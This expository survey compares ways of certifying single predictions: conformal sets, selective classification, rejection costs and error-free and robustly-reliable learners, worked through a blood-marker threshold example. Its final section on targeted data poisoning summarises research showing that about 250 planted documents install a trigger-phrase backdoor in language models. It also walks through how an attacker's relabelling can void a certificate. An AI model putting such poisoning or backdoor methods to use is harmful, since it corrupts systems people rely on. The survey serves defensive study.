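# Certificates for single predictions, compared with conformal prediction, selective classification and learning with rejection

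## What can it mean to guarantee a single prediction?

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email. In supervised machine learning, a program learns the rule from training data, which are examples labelled by people. Its developers then measure its test accuracy, the share of a separate set of labelled examples that the rule labels correctly. Test accuracy is an average over many inputs, which is usually enough for a spam filter. But a doctor deciding about one patient needs to know how far to rely on one answer. Some learning algorithms can prove that a particular label is correct if certain assumptions hold. Other methods come with a bound on how often they are wrong over many uses.

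*High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines three neural networks to sort images of single blood cells into nine types. It labelled about 99% of 3,205 test images from 16 patients correctly, and roughly 30 incorrectly. A haematologist looking at one image cannot tell from the 99% whether its label is wrong. The system's confidence scores help somewhat. It mistook a neutrophil with an oddly unsegmented nucleus for a monocyte, but its score was only 0.55, low enough to prompt a second look. On rare occasions, however, the system was both wrong and highly confident, often on unusual images such as one with two overlapping cells.

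The same difficulty arises when a model gives a risk instead of a label. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient with a predicted five-year risk of death of 0.3. The doctor would expect 70 of 100 people with the same characteristics to be alive after five years, but cannot know whether this patient will be one of them. Putting an interval around the risk does not resolve this uncertainty. For a hypothetical 54-year-old with a brain injury, the CRASH calculator gives a 0.59 risk of death or severe disability at six months, with an interval from 0.477 to 0.693. The interval reflects how much the estimate might have changed if researchers had fitted the model to a different sample of patients.

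### A small example and the basic terms

Suppose the input is a single number between 0 and 1, say the scaled level of some marker in the blood, and the label is positive or negative. The training data are 1,000 such numbers with their labels, spread roughly evenly over the interval. The largest negative point is at 0.498 and the smallest positive point is at 0.501. The 200 points between 0.5 and 0.7 are all positive. The learner considers only rules of the form "positive from $t$ upward", one for each threshold $t$.

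Those candidate rules make up the hypothesis class. A different problem would need a different class, such as all the straight lines that could separate two groups of points on a page. The rule with $t = 0.5$ fits all 1,000 training points, while the rule with $t = 0.7$ gets 200 of them wrong. The target function is the unknown rule that gives every input its true label, including inputs nobody has measured yet. Here it might be the rule with $t = 0.4993$, or it might not be a threshold rule at all.

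In the realizable setting, the target function belongs to the hypothesis class, so in the example the true label switches once, at some $t$, and stays switched. The agnostic setting does not assume this. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways realizability can fail. The class may be too narrow, as it would be if very high levels of the marker were harmless again. Or the inputs may not determine the label. For example, two patients may both measure 0.6 but only one is ill, because the illness also depends on something that nobody recorded. More training data fixes neither problem. A perfect fit to 1,000 points does not show that the setting is realizable either, since a single exception may lie between two of them.

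Other assumptions concern where the examples come from. The standard one is that they are drawn independently from one distribution. For example, each new patient comes from the same population, and knowing about one patient doesn't help predict the next. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption, requiring only that the examples be equally likely to appear in any order. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the example of sampling without replacement. If a clerk pulls records at random from an archive and does not put them back, each pull changes what is left, so the draws are not independent, but every order is equally likely.

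Real data can easily break even this weaker condition. Mehmood and colleagues set one of their thresholds on a calibration set (labelled examples held out from training) of 1,282 images from about six patients. They argue that the separation from training secures exchangeability. Holding the images out removes one obstacle, but images from the same patient share a smear, a stain and perhaps a disease, so an image from a seventh patient is not exchangeable with them.

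Finally, a classifier may abstain, either by declining to predict or by giving a label without any guarantee. In the interviews for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained that "The software will never say that it doesn't know." El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace research on abstention to work by Chow in 1957.

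Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to abstain. An input may fall where the learned rule is unreliable, for instance close to the boundary between the labels, or it may look unlike anything in the training data, as a marker level of 1.4 would in the example. El-Yaniv and Wiener point out that abstaining is easily abused, since a classifier that rejects every input never makes a mistake. An error guarantee therefore means little unless we also know how often the classifier answers.

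### Over what is the probability taken?

In the realizable setting, once the training data, the learned rule and the patient are fixed, nothing random is left, and the rule's label for that patient is either correct or incorrect. "This prediction is 99% certain" has a meaning only once we specify what varies: the patient, the training sample, or the outcomes among patients with the same measurements.

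This puzzle is closely related to what philosophers of science call the reference class problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) illustrates that problem with a forecaster who has to estimate Alice's chance of dying within twelve months. The forecaster can pick a group Alice belongs to and report the share of its members who died in a period of that length. But Alice belongs to many groups, defined for example by age, occupation or diagnosis, and their death rates can differ. *On Individual Risk* (2014) surveys the main attempts to define a probability for one person and finds that all of them fall short to some degree. Definitions that start from groups depend on which group is chosen, although a practical choice is often defensible. Starting from the individual avoids this ambiguity, but such definitions determine the probabilities only in the limit of infinitely many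 observations, and nobody can compute those probabilities.

Learning theorists mostly sidestep the dispute by stating which repetitions their probabilities refer to. Four forms of guarantee are in common use:

- The label given to this input is correct, provided that the target function is in the hypothesis class and nobody has altered more than a stated share of the training data.
- In at least 90% of draws of the calibration data and a new example, the set of labels that the method returns contains the true label.
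- At most 5% of the predictions that the system accepts are wrong, unless the sample used to set it up was an unlucky one.
- The expected cost of errors and abstentions together is near the lowest possible.

The guarantee in the first item is a correctness certificate. In *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) define a learner that attaches to each label a number $\eta$, the fraction of the training data that an adversary could have corrupted without making the label wrong. The basic version of this guarantee involves no probability. If its assumptions hold, the label for this particular input is correct, because all the hypotheses that the data have not ruled out agree on it. In *Proofs as Explanations*, Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2025) consider a doctor who wants to know why a classifier recommends a treatment for a particular patient,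 and they propose giving the doctor a few training examples that together prove the label. The guarantee requires the target function to be in the hypothesis class, and a doctor who doubts this has no fallback figure, such as 90%, to rely on.

Conformal prediction, the source of the second form, needs no hypothesis class. The method returns a set of labels $C(X)$, and Angelopoulos and colleagues state its guarantee as

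$$P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $X$ is a new input, $Y$ its true label and $\alpha$ an error level that the user picks, such as 0.1. This holds however poor the underlying model is, though a poor model leads to large sets. The probability covers both the calibration sample and the new draw, as *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (2026) spells out, and exchangeability is enough for it. One would like the same 90% for each patient separately, but *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that this is impossible in general without further assumptions. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, compare the difference to that between the average five-year survival rate for a cancer and a rate worked out from one patient's own clinical features.

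With selective classification, the third form, the user gets a single label or none. In the procedure from *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017), the user chooses a target error rate $r^*$ and a small probability $\delta$. The procedure then sets a confidence threshold so that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the labelled sample, the error rate among accepted predictions (the selective error) is no larger than $r^*$. The $\delta$ allows for the chance that an unrepresentative sample produces a threshold that misses the target. The error rate is an average over future accepted inputs, so the user still does not know whether any particular accepted prediction is wrong. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a target of 5% and $\delta = 0.001$, the classifier answered about 96% of the time on fresh test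 images and got 4.9% of those answers wrong.

The meaning of a 5% risk guarantee also depends on whether errors are counted as a share of all inputs or only of accepted ones. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) bounds the probability that the system accepts an input and gets it wrong, counted over all inputs, including those on which it abstains. If that probability is 5% and the system accepts half of its inputs, one accepted prediction in ten is wrong. A doctor who reads only the accepted predictions cares about the error rate among those predictions, which is what Geifman and El-Yaniv bound.

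The fourth form of guarantee comes from learning with rejection, where the designer assigns a loss to each outcome. In the scheme that Kompa and colleagues describe, the loss is 0 for a correct prediction, 1 for a wrong one and some amount $c$ in between for an abstention. If $c$ is 0.2, the average loss is lowest when the classifier abstains whenever the chance of error exceeds 20%. With two labels, setting $c$ above one half is pointless, as *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option* (2015) observes, because the likelier label is wrong at most half the time and guessing it therefore never has a higher expected loss than abstaining. The guarantee applies to the average loss over all cases, including abstentions, and does not separately limit errors among accepted predictions.

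The third and fourth forms are more similar than they appear. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes them by what the user must supply: a table of costs for one, and a target error rate or target share of accepted inputs for the other. Kompa and colleagues add that a rule for abstaining under one objective can be converted into a rule under the other. The choice therefore depends largely on which of these quantities people can specify. Geifman and El-Yaniv prefer to fix the error rate because they doubt that anyone can assign a sensible cost to an autopilot handing control back to the driver.

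### Two meanings of "coverage"

"Coverage" means different things in selective classification and conformal prediction. In selective classification, El-Yaniv and Wiener define it as the share of inputs on which the classifier makes a prediction. We call this the acceptance rate. In conformal prediction, coverage is the probability that the returned set contains the true label, which we call set coverage. A system that returned every possible label for every input would have a set coverage of 100%, but its acceptance rate would be zero if we counted such answers as abstentions.

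*Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* compares conformal and selective prediction on MASSIVE, a collection of requests to voice assistants in which the label is what the user wants done. At $\alpha = 0.10$, the conformal method has 90.4% coverage and the selective method has 94.0%, but these figures measure different things, so the higher one doesn't mean the selective method did better. The conformal set contained the true label for 90.4% of requests and held 1.67 labels on average. The selective method answered 94.0% of requests with one label each, and some of those answers were wrong.

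Mehmood and colleagues report a set coverage of 94.2% against a target of 95%, and they also plot a "risk–coverage curve", a term also used in selective classification. In the curves of Geifman and El-Yaniv, the error rate generally falls as coverage falls, because the classifier abstains on its least confident predictions first. Mehmood and colleagues write that risk rises as coverage falls, and describe this as expected. That is true if coverage means set coverage and risk means the share of sets that miss the true label, since the two then add up to 100%. A reader who mistook their curve for a selective classification curve would conclude that the classifier does worse the more often it abstains.

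## How can a learner prove that one of its predictions is correct?

A learner can prove that a label is correct by elimination. It starts with the whole hypothesis class and discards every hypothesis that gets any training example wrong. For a new input, it predicts a label if all the remaining hypotheses agree on it, and abstains otherwise.

The remaining hypotheses form the version space, and the inputs on which all of them agree form the agreement region. In the blood-marker example, the rule "positive from $t$ upward" fits all 1,000 points if $t$ is above the largest negative point, 0.498, and no higher than the smallest positive one, 0.501. Every such rule labels levels up to 0.498 negative and levels from 0.501 upward positive, but the rules disagree in between. For example, a patient at 0.4995 is positive under the rule with $t = 0.499$ but negative under the one with $t = 0.5$. If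 the levels of new patients are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the learner abstains on about 0.3% of them.

In the realizable setting, an accepted prediction is provably correct. The target function is one of the learner's initial hypotheses. It produced the training labels, so it fits all of them and stays in the version space. Every hypothesis in the version space gives the same label to an input in the agreement region. The target function is one of these hypotheses, so that label is correct.

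This argument doesn't use probability. The proof holds even if an adversary picked the training inputs, as long as the labels are right. The new input doesn't have to resemble the training data either. For example, all the surviving rules label a marker level of 1.4 positive, so the learner certifies "positive" there, although it has never seen a level above 1. If very high levels are harmless, the target function isn't a threshold rule and the certificate is wrong.

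The distribution affects only how often the learner abstains. If the next hundred patients all had levels near 0.4995, it would abstain on all of them and make no mistakes. Wrong training labels are more dangerous. Suppose the true threshold is 0.4993 and a clerk has entered the patient at 0.501 as negative. The surviving thresholds then all lie above 0.501, so the learner certifies "negative" for a patient at 0.5, who is positive.

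### Rivest and Sloan's reliable learner

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, formally defined this kind of learning. They started from Leslie Valiant's 1984 model, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A PAC learner receives random labelled examples and must find, in reasonable computing time, a rule whose error rate is below a small $\varepsilon$. It may fail with a small probability $\delta$, because the sample may be unrepresentative. The rule labels every input, with no sign of which labels are wrong.

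Rivest and Sloan instead ask for a program that answers "Yes", "No" or "I don't know". They call the learner reliable if its program answers "Yes" only on positive inputs and "No" only on negative ones. Abstaining on everything would satisfy this condition, so they add a second one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the program must answer "I don't know" on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. They say that an algorithm meeting both conditions "reliably probably almost always usefully learns". The words "probably" and "almost always" apply only to usefulness, so an unlucky sample can make the program abstain too often but cannot make it give a wrong answer.

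Rivest and Sloan's main example is a simplified version of the American tax rule for who counts as a dependant. The person must get more than half of their support from the taxpayer and must not file a joint return. The person must also either be a child or parent with an income below $1,900 or be a child who is under 19 or in college. Valiant had given strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can learn every rule of this general kind from examples alone. Rivest and Sloan therefore give the learner a teacher, who breaks the rule into steps that each join two conditions with "and" or "or". The tax rule takes seven steps. The teacher labels examples for the first step until the learner has finished with it, then moves on to the second.

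At each step, the learner keeps every formula that fits the examples instead of choosing one. Sloan (1989) credits Rivest with the idea in the acknowledgements of his doctoral thesis, *Computational Learning Theory*: "why not just keep all the possibilities for the right function?" The list stays manageable because each step joins only two conditions, either of which may be negated, with "and" or "or". By the seventh step, the learner has thirteen conditions to choose from (seven facts about the person and the results of six earlier steps), so there are 624 ways to join two of them.

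To classify a new person, the program goes through the steps in order. If all the surviving formulas for a step agree, it takes their common answer and continues. If they disagree, it stops and outputs "I don't know". During training, the teacher does not supply the results of earlier steps, so the learner uses an example for a step only if the surviving formulas for every earlier step agree on it. The learner then has the correct intermediate results, so the correct formula for the current step also survives.

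Rivest and Sloan illustrate abstention with an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening ancestors have all died. The training examples may well not settle how to classify such a rare case, and the program can then abstain instead of misclassifying her. It can also report the step at which the formulas disagreed, so that the learner can ask the teacher for more examples of that step. The method depends on correct labels. Sloan adapts it to noisy labels, but it is then reliable only with probability $1-\delta$.

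### Why no error-free learner can accept more

Hopkins, Kane and Lovett write in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) that researchers had mostly abandoned this model by the early 1990s. Jyrki Kivinen had proved that even simple classes, such as rectangles, can require an exponential number of examples. El-Yaniv and Wiener revived the idea in 2010 under the name "perfect selective classification", and other researchers have since called it "confident learning".

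The "consistent selective strategy" of El-Yaniv and Wiener is the elimination procedure described above, stated for any hypothesis class.

They prove that no learner that guarantees zero error can accept more inputs than this. If another learner accepts an input outside the agreement region, two hypotheses that fit the training data disagree on that input, and the learner's label contradicts at least one of them. If that hypothesis were the target function, the learner could have received the same training data and given the same label, which would have been wrong. In the example, labeling 0.4995 positive may be correct, but the training data don't prove it, because the true threshold could be 0.5, which would make the label wrong.

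This differs from the usual practice of abstaining when a confidence score is low. For linear classifiers, which separate the two labels with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, a common score is the distance from the line. A point may be close to the chosen line even though every other line that fits the data gives it the same label, and in that case rejecting it gains nothing. El-Yaniv and Wiener report that the distance method performed better once they stopped it from rejecting such points.

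### The price of certainty

How much does an error-free learner accept? For a finite class $F$ and $m$ independent training examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{acceptance rate} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1}{m}\left(|F|\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $|F|$ is the number of hypotheses. If there are fewer possible inputs than hypotheses, the number of inputs can replace $|F|$. The bound holds for every distribution, provided that the training examples and new inputs come from the same one.

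In the proof, a set of hypotheses is bad if its members disagree on at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. All members of a bad set can fit the training data only if no training input falls where they disagree, because any label there would contradict at least one of them. With $m$ independent draws, this happens with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. The class has $2^{|F|}$ subsets, so the probability that all members of some bad set fit the data is at most $2^{|F|}e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the bound. If there is no such set, the version space is not bad, so its members agree on more than a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of inputs.

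Ordinary learning, where the classifier labels everything and may make mistakes, has a similar bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, any hypothesis that fits the training data has an error rate of at most

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\ln|F| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

The proof is almost the same, but it only has to exclude single hypotheses with a high error rate, and there are at most $|F|$ of those. The proof for an error-free learner has to exclude bad sets of hypotheses, of which there can be $2^{|F|}$. The logarithms of these two numbers are $\ln|F|$ and $|F|\ln 2$.

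The difference is large in practice. Suppose the thresholds in the blood-marker example can only be 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, which makes 101 hypotheses. With 1,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the ordinary bound limits the error rate to about 0.8%, and the other bound guarantees an acceptance rate of about 93%. With steps of 0.001, there are 1,001 hypotheses. The ordinary bound rises only to 1.0%, but the guaranteed acceptance rate falls to 30%.

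On the actual data, however, only the thresholds 0.499, 0.5 and 0.501 remain on the finer grid, so the learner accepts about 99.8% of evenly spread inputs, far more than the bound of 30%. The bound is so low because it has to hold for every class of the same size, and the learner does much worse on some classes than on thresholds.

In one such class, exactly one of 1,000 batches of a drug is contaminated, and there is one hypothesis for each batch. Inspectors test 500 batches and find them all clean. Any of the other 500 could be the contaminated one, so an error-free learner has to abstain on all of them. An ordinary learner can guess that it is batch 700. At worst it is wrong about two batches, number 700 and the contaminated one, an error rate of 0.2%. El-Yaniv and Wiener use a class of this form to show that their bound is tight up to a constant factor. For some distributions, an unlucky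 sample forces every error-free learner to abstain on a share of inputs of roughly $|F|/8m$.

Later work replaced $|F|$ with a better measure of difficulty. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (Hanneke, 2015) uses the "star number", $s$. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains one hypothesis and, for each input in the set, another hypothesis that disagrees with the first on that input and no other in the set. For thresholds it is 2, because moving the threshold can change the label of the nearest input on either side, but cannot reach a third without changing one of those two. For the 1,000 batches it is 999. Hanneke shows that, for any distribution, the abstention rate is at most $(s + \ln(1/\delta))/m$, up to a constant factor, with probability at least $1-\delta$. This bound also covers infinite classes with a finite star number, such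 as the set of all thresholds.

### Linear classifiers

The star number is infinite for straight lines in the plane. El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a distribution on which every error-free learner must reject everything, however many examples it has. The inputs lie on two circular arcs that bulge towards each other like the brackets in ")(", and a line between the arcs separates the positive inputs from the negative ones.

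The tangent at a new point on the right-hand arc touches that arc nowhere else and has the other arc entirely on its far side. Moving the tangent slightly towards the right-hand arc cuts off the new point but leaves every training point on its correct side. The moved line therefore fits all the training data and gives the new point the wrong label. The same is true of every point on either arc that is not in the training data, and new draws almost surely never repeat a training point, so the agreement region has probability zero.

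A learner that tolerates a few errors can label every point on these arcs, even though one that tolerates none can't label any. Lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3, meaning that they can label some sets of three points in every possible way, but no set of four. Given that dimension, a standard bound that El-Yaniv and Wiener quote implies that, with 95% probability, any line that fits 1,000 examples has an error rate of at most about 5%.

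The arcs are unusual because removing any training point would allow new lines to fit. In more typical data, most points lie well inside the cloud of points with the same label, and only those on the outside restrict which lines fit. El-Yaniv and Wiener therefore measure the size of the smallest subset of the training data that gives the same version space as the full sample. In the threshold example, this subset consists of the two points at 0.498 and 0.501. The smaller the subset is relative to the full sample, the higher the acceptance rate they can guarantee.

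They apply this to mixtures of Gaussians, distributions made up of a fixed number of bell-shaped clusters. With inputs described by $d$ numbers, the outer points of such data number only about $(\log m)^{d-1}$ on average. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the acceptance rate is then at least

$$1 - O\!\left(\frac{(\log m)^{d^2}}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{\delta^{(d+3)/2}}\right),$$

where $O(\cdot)$ hides a constant factor. The learner does not need to know where the clusters are. For any fixed $d$, its acceptance rate approaches 100% as the sample grows.

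El-Yaniv and Wiener see this as a strong sign that error-free learning could be useful in applications, but the formula is encouraging only in low dimensions. With $d = 10$, the numerator is $(\log m)^{100}$, and even ignoring the hidden constant and $\delta$, the bound guarantees nothing until $m$ exceeds about $10^{281}$. The learner may well accept much more than the bound guarantees. In *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning*, Wiener, Hanneke and El-Yaniv (2014) later used the same subset to get sharper results for Gaussian mixtures.

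High dimensions still make error-free learning difficult, and this is not just a weakness of the proof. Hopkins and colleagues consider inputs spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. They show that any error-free learner needs about $(1/\varepsilon)^{(d+1)/2}$ labelled examples to reduce its abstention rate to $\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend only on $d$. For an abstention rate of 5%, this expression is about 90 in two dimensions and about 14 million in ten. The number of examples needed for ordinary learning grows only in proportion to $d/\varepsilon$.

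Hopkins and colleagues show that a learner can overcome this obstacle if it can also ask which of two inputs lies further towards the positive side. For example, it might ask a doctor which of two patients is more clearly ill. If the distribution is neither too spread out nor too concentrated near any one line, the learner then needs about as many examples as in ordinary learning.

### Checking agreement without listing the hypotheses

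Infinitely many lines may fit a training set, so a program cannot check the label each one gives a new input. El-Yaniv and Wiener's method needs only two checks per input. The program adds the input to the training data with a positive label and tests whether any line separates the positives from the negatives, then repeats the test with a negative label. If a line exists in both cases, two hypotheses in the version space give the input different labels, and the learner abstains. If a line exists in only one case, the label used in that case is certain. If neither case has a line, no line fits the training data, and the assumption of a linear target function with correct labels has failed.

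There are fast tests for linear separability, so the procedure is practical for linear classifiers. The same two checks work for any hypothesis class where a program can decide whether some hypothesis fits a given set of labels. In the threshold example, a patient at 0.6 cannot be negative, because any threshold above 0.6 would mislabel the positive training point at 0.501.

Applying the idea to deep neural networks requires a more restricted class. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (Khosravani, 2026) keeps a network's internal representation of the images fixed and considers only the final step that turns it into a label. The method assumes a limit on how fast the scores for each label can change between similar images, so a labelled image can determine the labels of others close to it. It predicts only where every final step within these limits gives the same label. On two standard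 image collections, it made predictions for a non-trivial share of images using few labels. The method certifies agreement, which guarantees a correct label only if one of those final steps labels every image correctly. Fixing the representation does not ensure that such a step exists.

A learner can also use the agreement region to decide which labels to request. If every surviving hypothesis gives an input the same label, a human label for that input adds no information, so the learner can ask for labels only where it would otherwise abstain. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed this strategy in 1994. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2012), in *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification*, prove that it needs few labels if the abstention rate falls quickly as the sample grows. For linear classifiers on Gaussian mixtures, it needs exponentially fewer labels than labelling every example.

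### When inputs arrive one at a time

The bounds on abstention so far assume random draws. This is unrealistic for a robot exploring a building, because its decisions affect what it sees next. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) therefore lets an adversary choose the inputs, which arrive one at a time. The learner either predicts or answers "I don't know", and it sees the true label only if it abstains. In the simplest version, without noise, it must never predict wrongly, and the number of abstentions must have a fixed limit. The learner can again use elimination, abstaining only when at least two surviving hypotheses disagree, so that the true label eliminates at least one of them. A class of $|H|$ hypotheses therefore leads to at most $|H|-1$ abstentions.

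Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one regular starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who the two are. With ten regulars there are 90 possible pairs, so the owner has to answer "I don't know" on at most 89 evenings. Memorising the outcome for every possible group could require that answer on 1,024 evenings.

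Other classes require many more abstentions. Consider rules of the form "positive if all of these conditions hold", with $n$ possible conditions. A learner that is allowed to guess makes at most $n+1$ mistakes, but one that must never be wrong may have to abstain on the order of $2^{n/2}$ times. With 40 conditions, that means at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million abstentions. With unrestricted thresholds, the number of abstentions has no limit, since the adversary can always choose another input from the gap where the surviving thresholds disagree. When inputs were drawn at random from a uniform distribution, the same gap contained 0.3% of them.

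*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) studies a setting between these two, in which some inputs are drawn at random from an unknown distribution and an adversary supplies the rest. It proves a trade-off between wrong answers and abstentions. The original framework also requires a hypothesis class that can represent the truth exactly. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) describes this requirement as a major limitation and tries to relax it.

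## Does the certificate hold if the training data has been tampered with?

In the blood-marker example, a clerk's single error at 0.501 made the elimination learner certify a wrong label at 0.5. An attacker could have introduced the same error deliberately to get that label. Balcan and colleagues designed their learner to withstand such tampering.

### Attacks aimed at one input

Data poisoning means altering training data to change what the trained system does. Classic theory dealt with attackers who want to raise the overall error rate. A targeted attacker cares about a single input, and the learner doesn't know which one. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data so that the bank approves his application. The bank's other decisions can stay as accurate as before,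 so testing the system on other applicants may not reveal the tampering.

In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) note that such an attacker might replace, add or remove examples, or flip their labels. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) controlled how a network classified one chosen test image by adding correctly labelled images to the training set. One added image was enough when they adapted an existing network to a new task, but they needed about 50 when they trained the whole network.

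The elimination learner's proof holds even if an adversary chooses the training inputs, so correctly labelled examples can't mislead the learner. A certificate therefore has to withstand wrong labels. Neural networks are vulnerable even to correctly labelled examples, because training picks one of the many rules that fit the data, and a few extra examples can change which one it picks.

The number of bad examples a developer should expect may not grow with the size of the training set. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in the training text of language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This is a backdoor attack, so the attacker also has to insert the trigger later. They found that 250 documents were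 enough at every model size and 100 were not, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

### The robustly-reliable learner

Balcan and colleagues' learner returns a label $y$ and a number $\eta$ for each input. The label is correct if the target function is in the hypothesis class and at most a fraction $\eta$ of the training data is corrupt. This holds even if the attacker knows the new input in advance, chooses which examples to corrupt, and changes both their inputs and labels. A negative $\eta$ means that the learner abstains.

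The elimination learner discards a hypothesis after one error, so corrupted examples can make it discard the target function. The target function is right about every uncorrupted example, so if at most a fraction $\eta$ of the data is corrupt, its training error is at most $\eta$. The learner can therefore keep every hypothesis with a training error of at most $\eta$ and check whether they all agree on the new input. With $\eta = 0$, these hypotheses are the version space. A larger $\eta$ keeps more hypotheses and makes disagreement more likely. The learner reports the largest $\eta$ at which they all agree.

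The learner can find this number without listing any hypotheses. For each label, it finds the lowest training error, $\epsilon_+$ or $\epsilon_-$, of any hypothesis that gives the new input $x$ that label. To do this, it adds $m+1$ copies of $x$ with that label to the $m$ training examples, then runs an ordinary ERM program, which finds the hypothesis with the fewest training errors. A hypothesis that gives $x$ the other label gets all $m+1$ copies wrong, which is more errors than any hypothesis can make on the original data. ERM therefore never chooses it if the class contains a hypothesis that gives $x$ the label being tested.

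After running ERM once for each label, the learner outputs the label with the lower error, together with

$$\eta = \max(\epsilon_+, \epsilon_-) - \frac{1}{m}.$$

If the two errors are equal, it abstains.

Suppose the learner outputs "positive". Every hypothesis that labels $x$ negative then has a training error of at least $\epsilon_-$, which equals $\eta + 1/m$. If the attacker has stayed within the budget, the target function has a training error of at most $\eta$, so it must label $x$ positive, and the learner's output is correct. As with elimination, this holds wherever the inputs come from.

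In the blood-marker example, consider a patient at 0.7. A rule that labels this patient negative must have a threshold above 0.7, so it misclassifies at least the 200 positive points between 0.5 and 0.7. The rule with $t = 0.5$ labels the patient positive and misclassifies no points. The learner outputs "positive" with $\eta = 0.200 - 0.001 = 0.199$. The label is correct unless at least 200 of the 1,000 examples are corrupt.

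$\eta$ is smaller closer to the boundary. At 0.51, a rule that gives a negative label gets only about ten training points wrong, so $\eta$ is about 0.009. With the clerk's slip in the data, the learner still labels the patient at 0.5 negative, but $\eta = 0$ because a rule that labels this patient positive gets only one example wrong. From this, the user can see that a single bad record would void the guarantee.

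The training errors can also show that some of the data is corrupt. If the target function is in the class and even the best hypothesis in the class gets 3% of the examples wrong, at least 3% of the examples must be corrupt. The user still has to supply an upper limit on the corruption, for example from knowing who had access to the records, because the training errors can't provide one.

### What an attacker can do to the certificate

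The 0.199 at $x = 0.7$ applies to the data the learner has received, so an attacker who starts from clean data may need fewer than 200 changes to cause harm.

Suppose the 1,000 examples are clean and the attacker can change 99 of them. Any rule that labels 0.7 negative still gets at least 101 examples wrong, and the rule with $t = 0.5$ gets at most 99 wrong. The learner outputs "positive" with $\eta$ of at least 0.100, which covers the 99 changes. If the attacker can change 100 examples, they can relabel the 100 points just below 0.7 as negative. The best rule that labels 0.7 positive and the best rule that labels it negative then each get exactly 100 examples wrong, so the learner abstains.

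An attacker who changes 150 examples can make the learner output a wrong label by replacing 150 of the positive points between 0.5 and 0.7 with negative examples at exactly 0.7. A threshold just above 0.7 then gets only the remaining 50 positive points wrong, while every rule that labels 0.7 positive gets at least 150 wrong. The learner outputs "negative" with $\eta = 0.149$. The patient is positive, but the certificate isn't false, because it covers only up to 149 corrupt examples and there are 150. It would mislead only a user who wrongly believed that the attacker could not have changed more than 149.

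Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can do better against 100 changes. Suppose the learner sees the 200 points between 0.5 and 0.7 with half labelled positive and half negative. The true threshold may be 0.4993 and the attacker relabelled 100 positive points, or it may be just above 0.7 and the attacker relabelled 100 negative ones. The data are identical in both cases, but the patient at 0.7 is positive in the first and negative in the second. Whichever label the learner gives this patient will be wrong in one of the cases, and a certificate with an $\eta$ of 0.1 or more would be false there.

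In the general result, the distance between two hypotheses is the share of clean training inputs that they label differently. An attacker with budget $\eta$ can push the certificate for an input below $\eta$ if and only if two hypotheses within distance $2\eta$ of the target function disagree on that input.

The half-and-half relabelling proves one direction. If some hypothesis within distance $2\eta$ of the target function disagrees with it on the input, the attacker relabels half of the training points on which the two differ. This changes at most a fraction $\eta$ of the examples, and the learner cannot tell which of the two is the target. For the other direction, any hypothesis with error at most $\eta$ on the corrupted data has error at most $2\eta$ on the clean data, because the attacker changed at most a fraction $\eta$ of the examples. The target function makes no errors on the clean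 data, so any such hypothesis lies within distance $2\eta$ of it. If all hypotheses within that distance agree on the input, the learner's certificate is at least $\eta$.

For the blood marker, thresholds from about 0.48 to 0.52 are within reach with a budget of 1%, so the learner can protect roughly the 96% of evenly spread inputs outside this range. With a budget of 5%, it can protect about 80%.

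Balcan and colleagues also consider learners whose certificates may be false for an unlucky share $\gamma$ of training samples. Tolerating these failures helps little: it can raise the expected share of protected inputs by at most $2\gamma$, up to small sampling terms. Without an attacker, however, tolerating a few errors could let a learner label every point on the two facing arcs instead of none.

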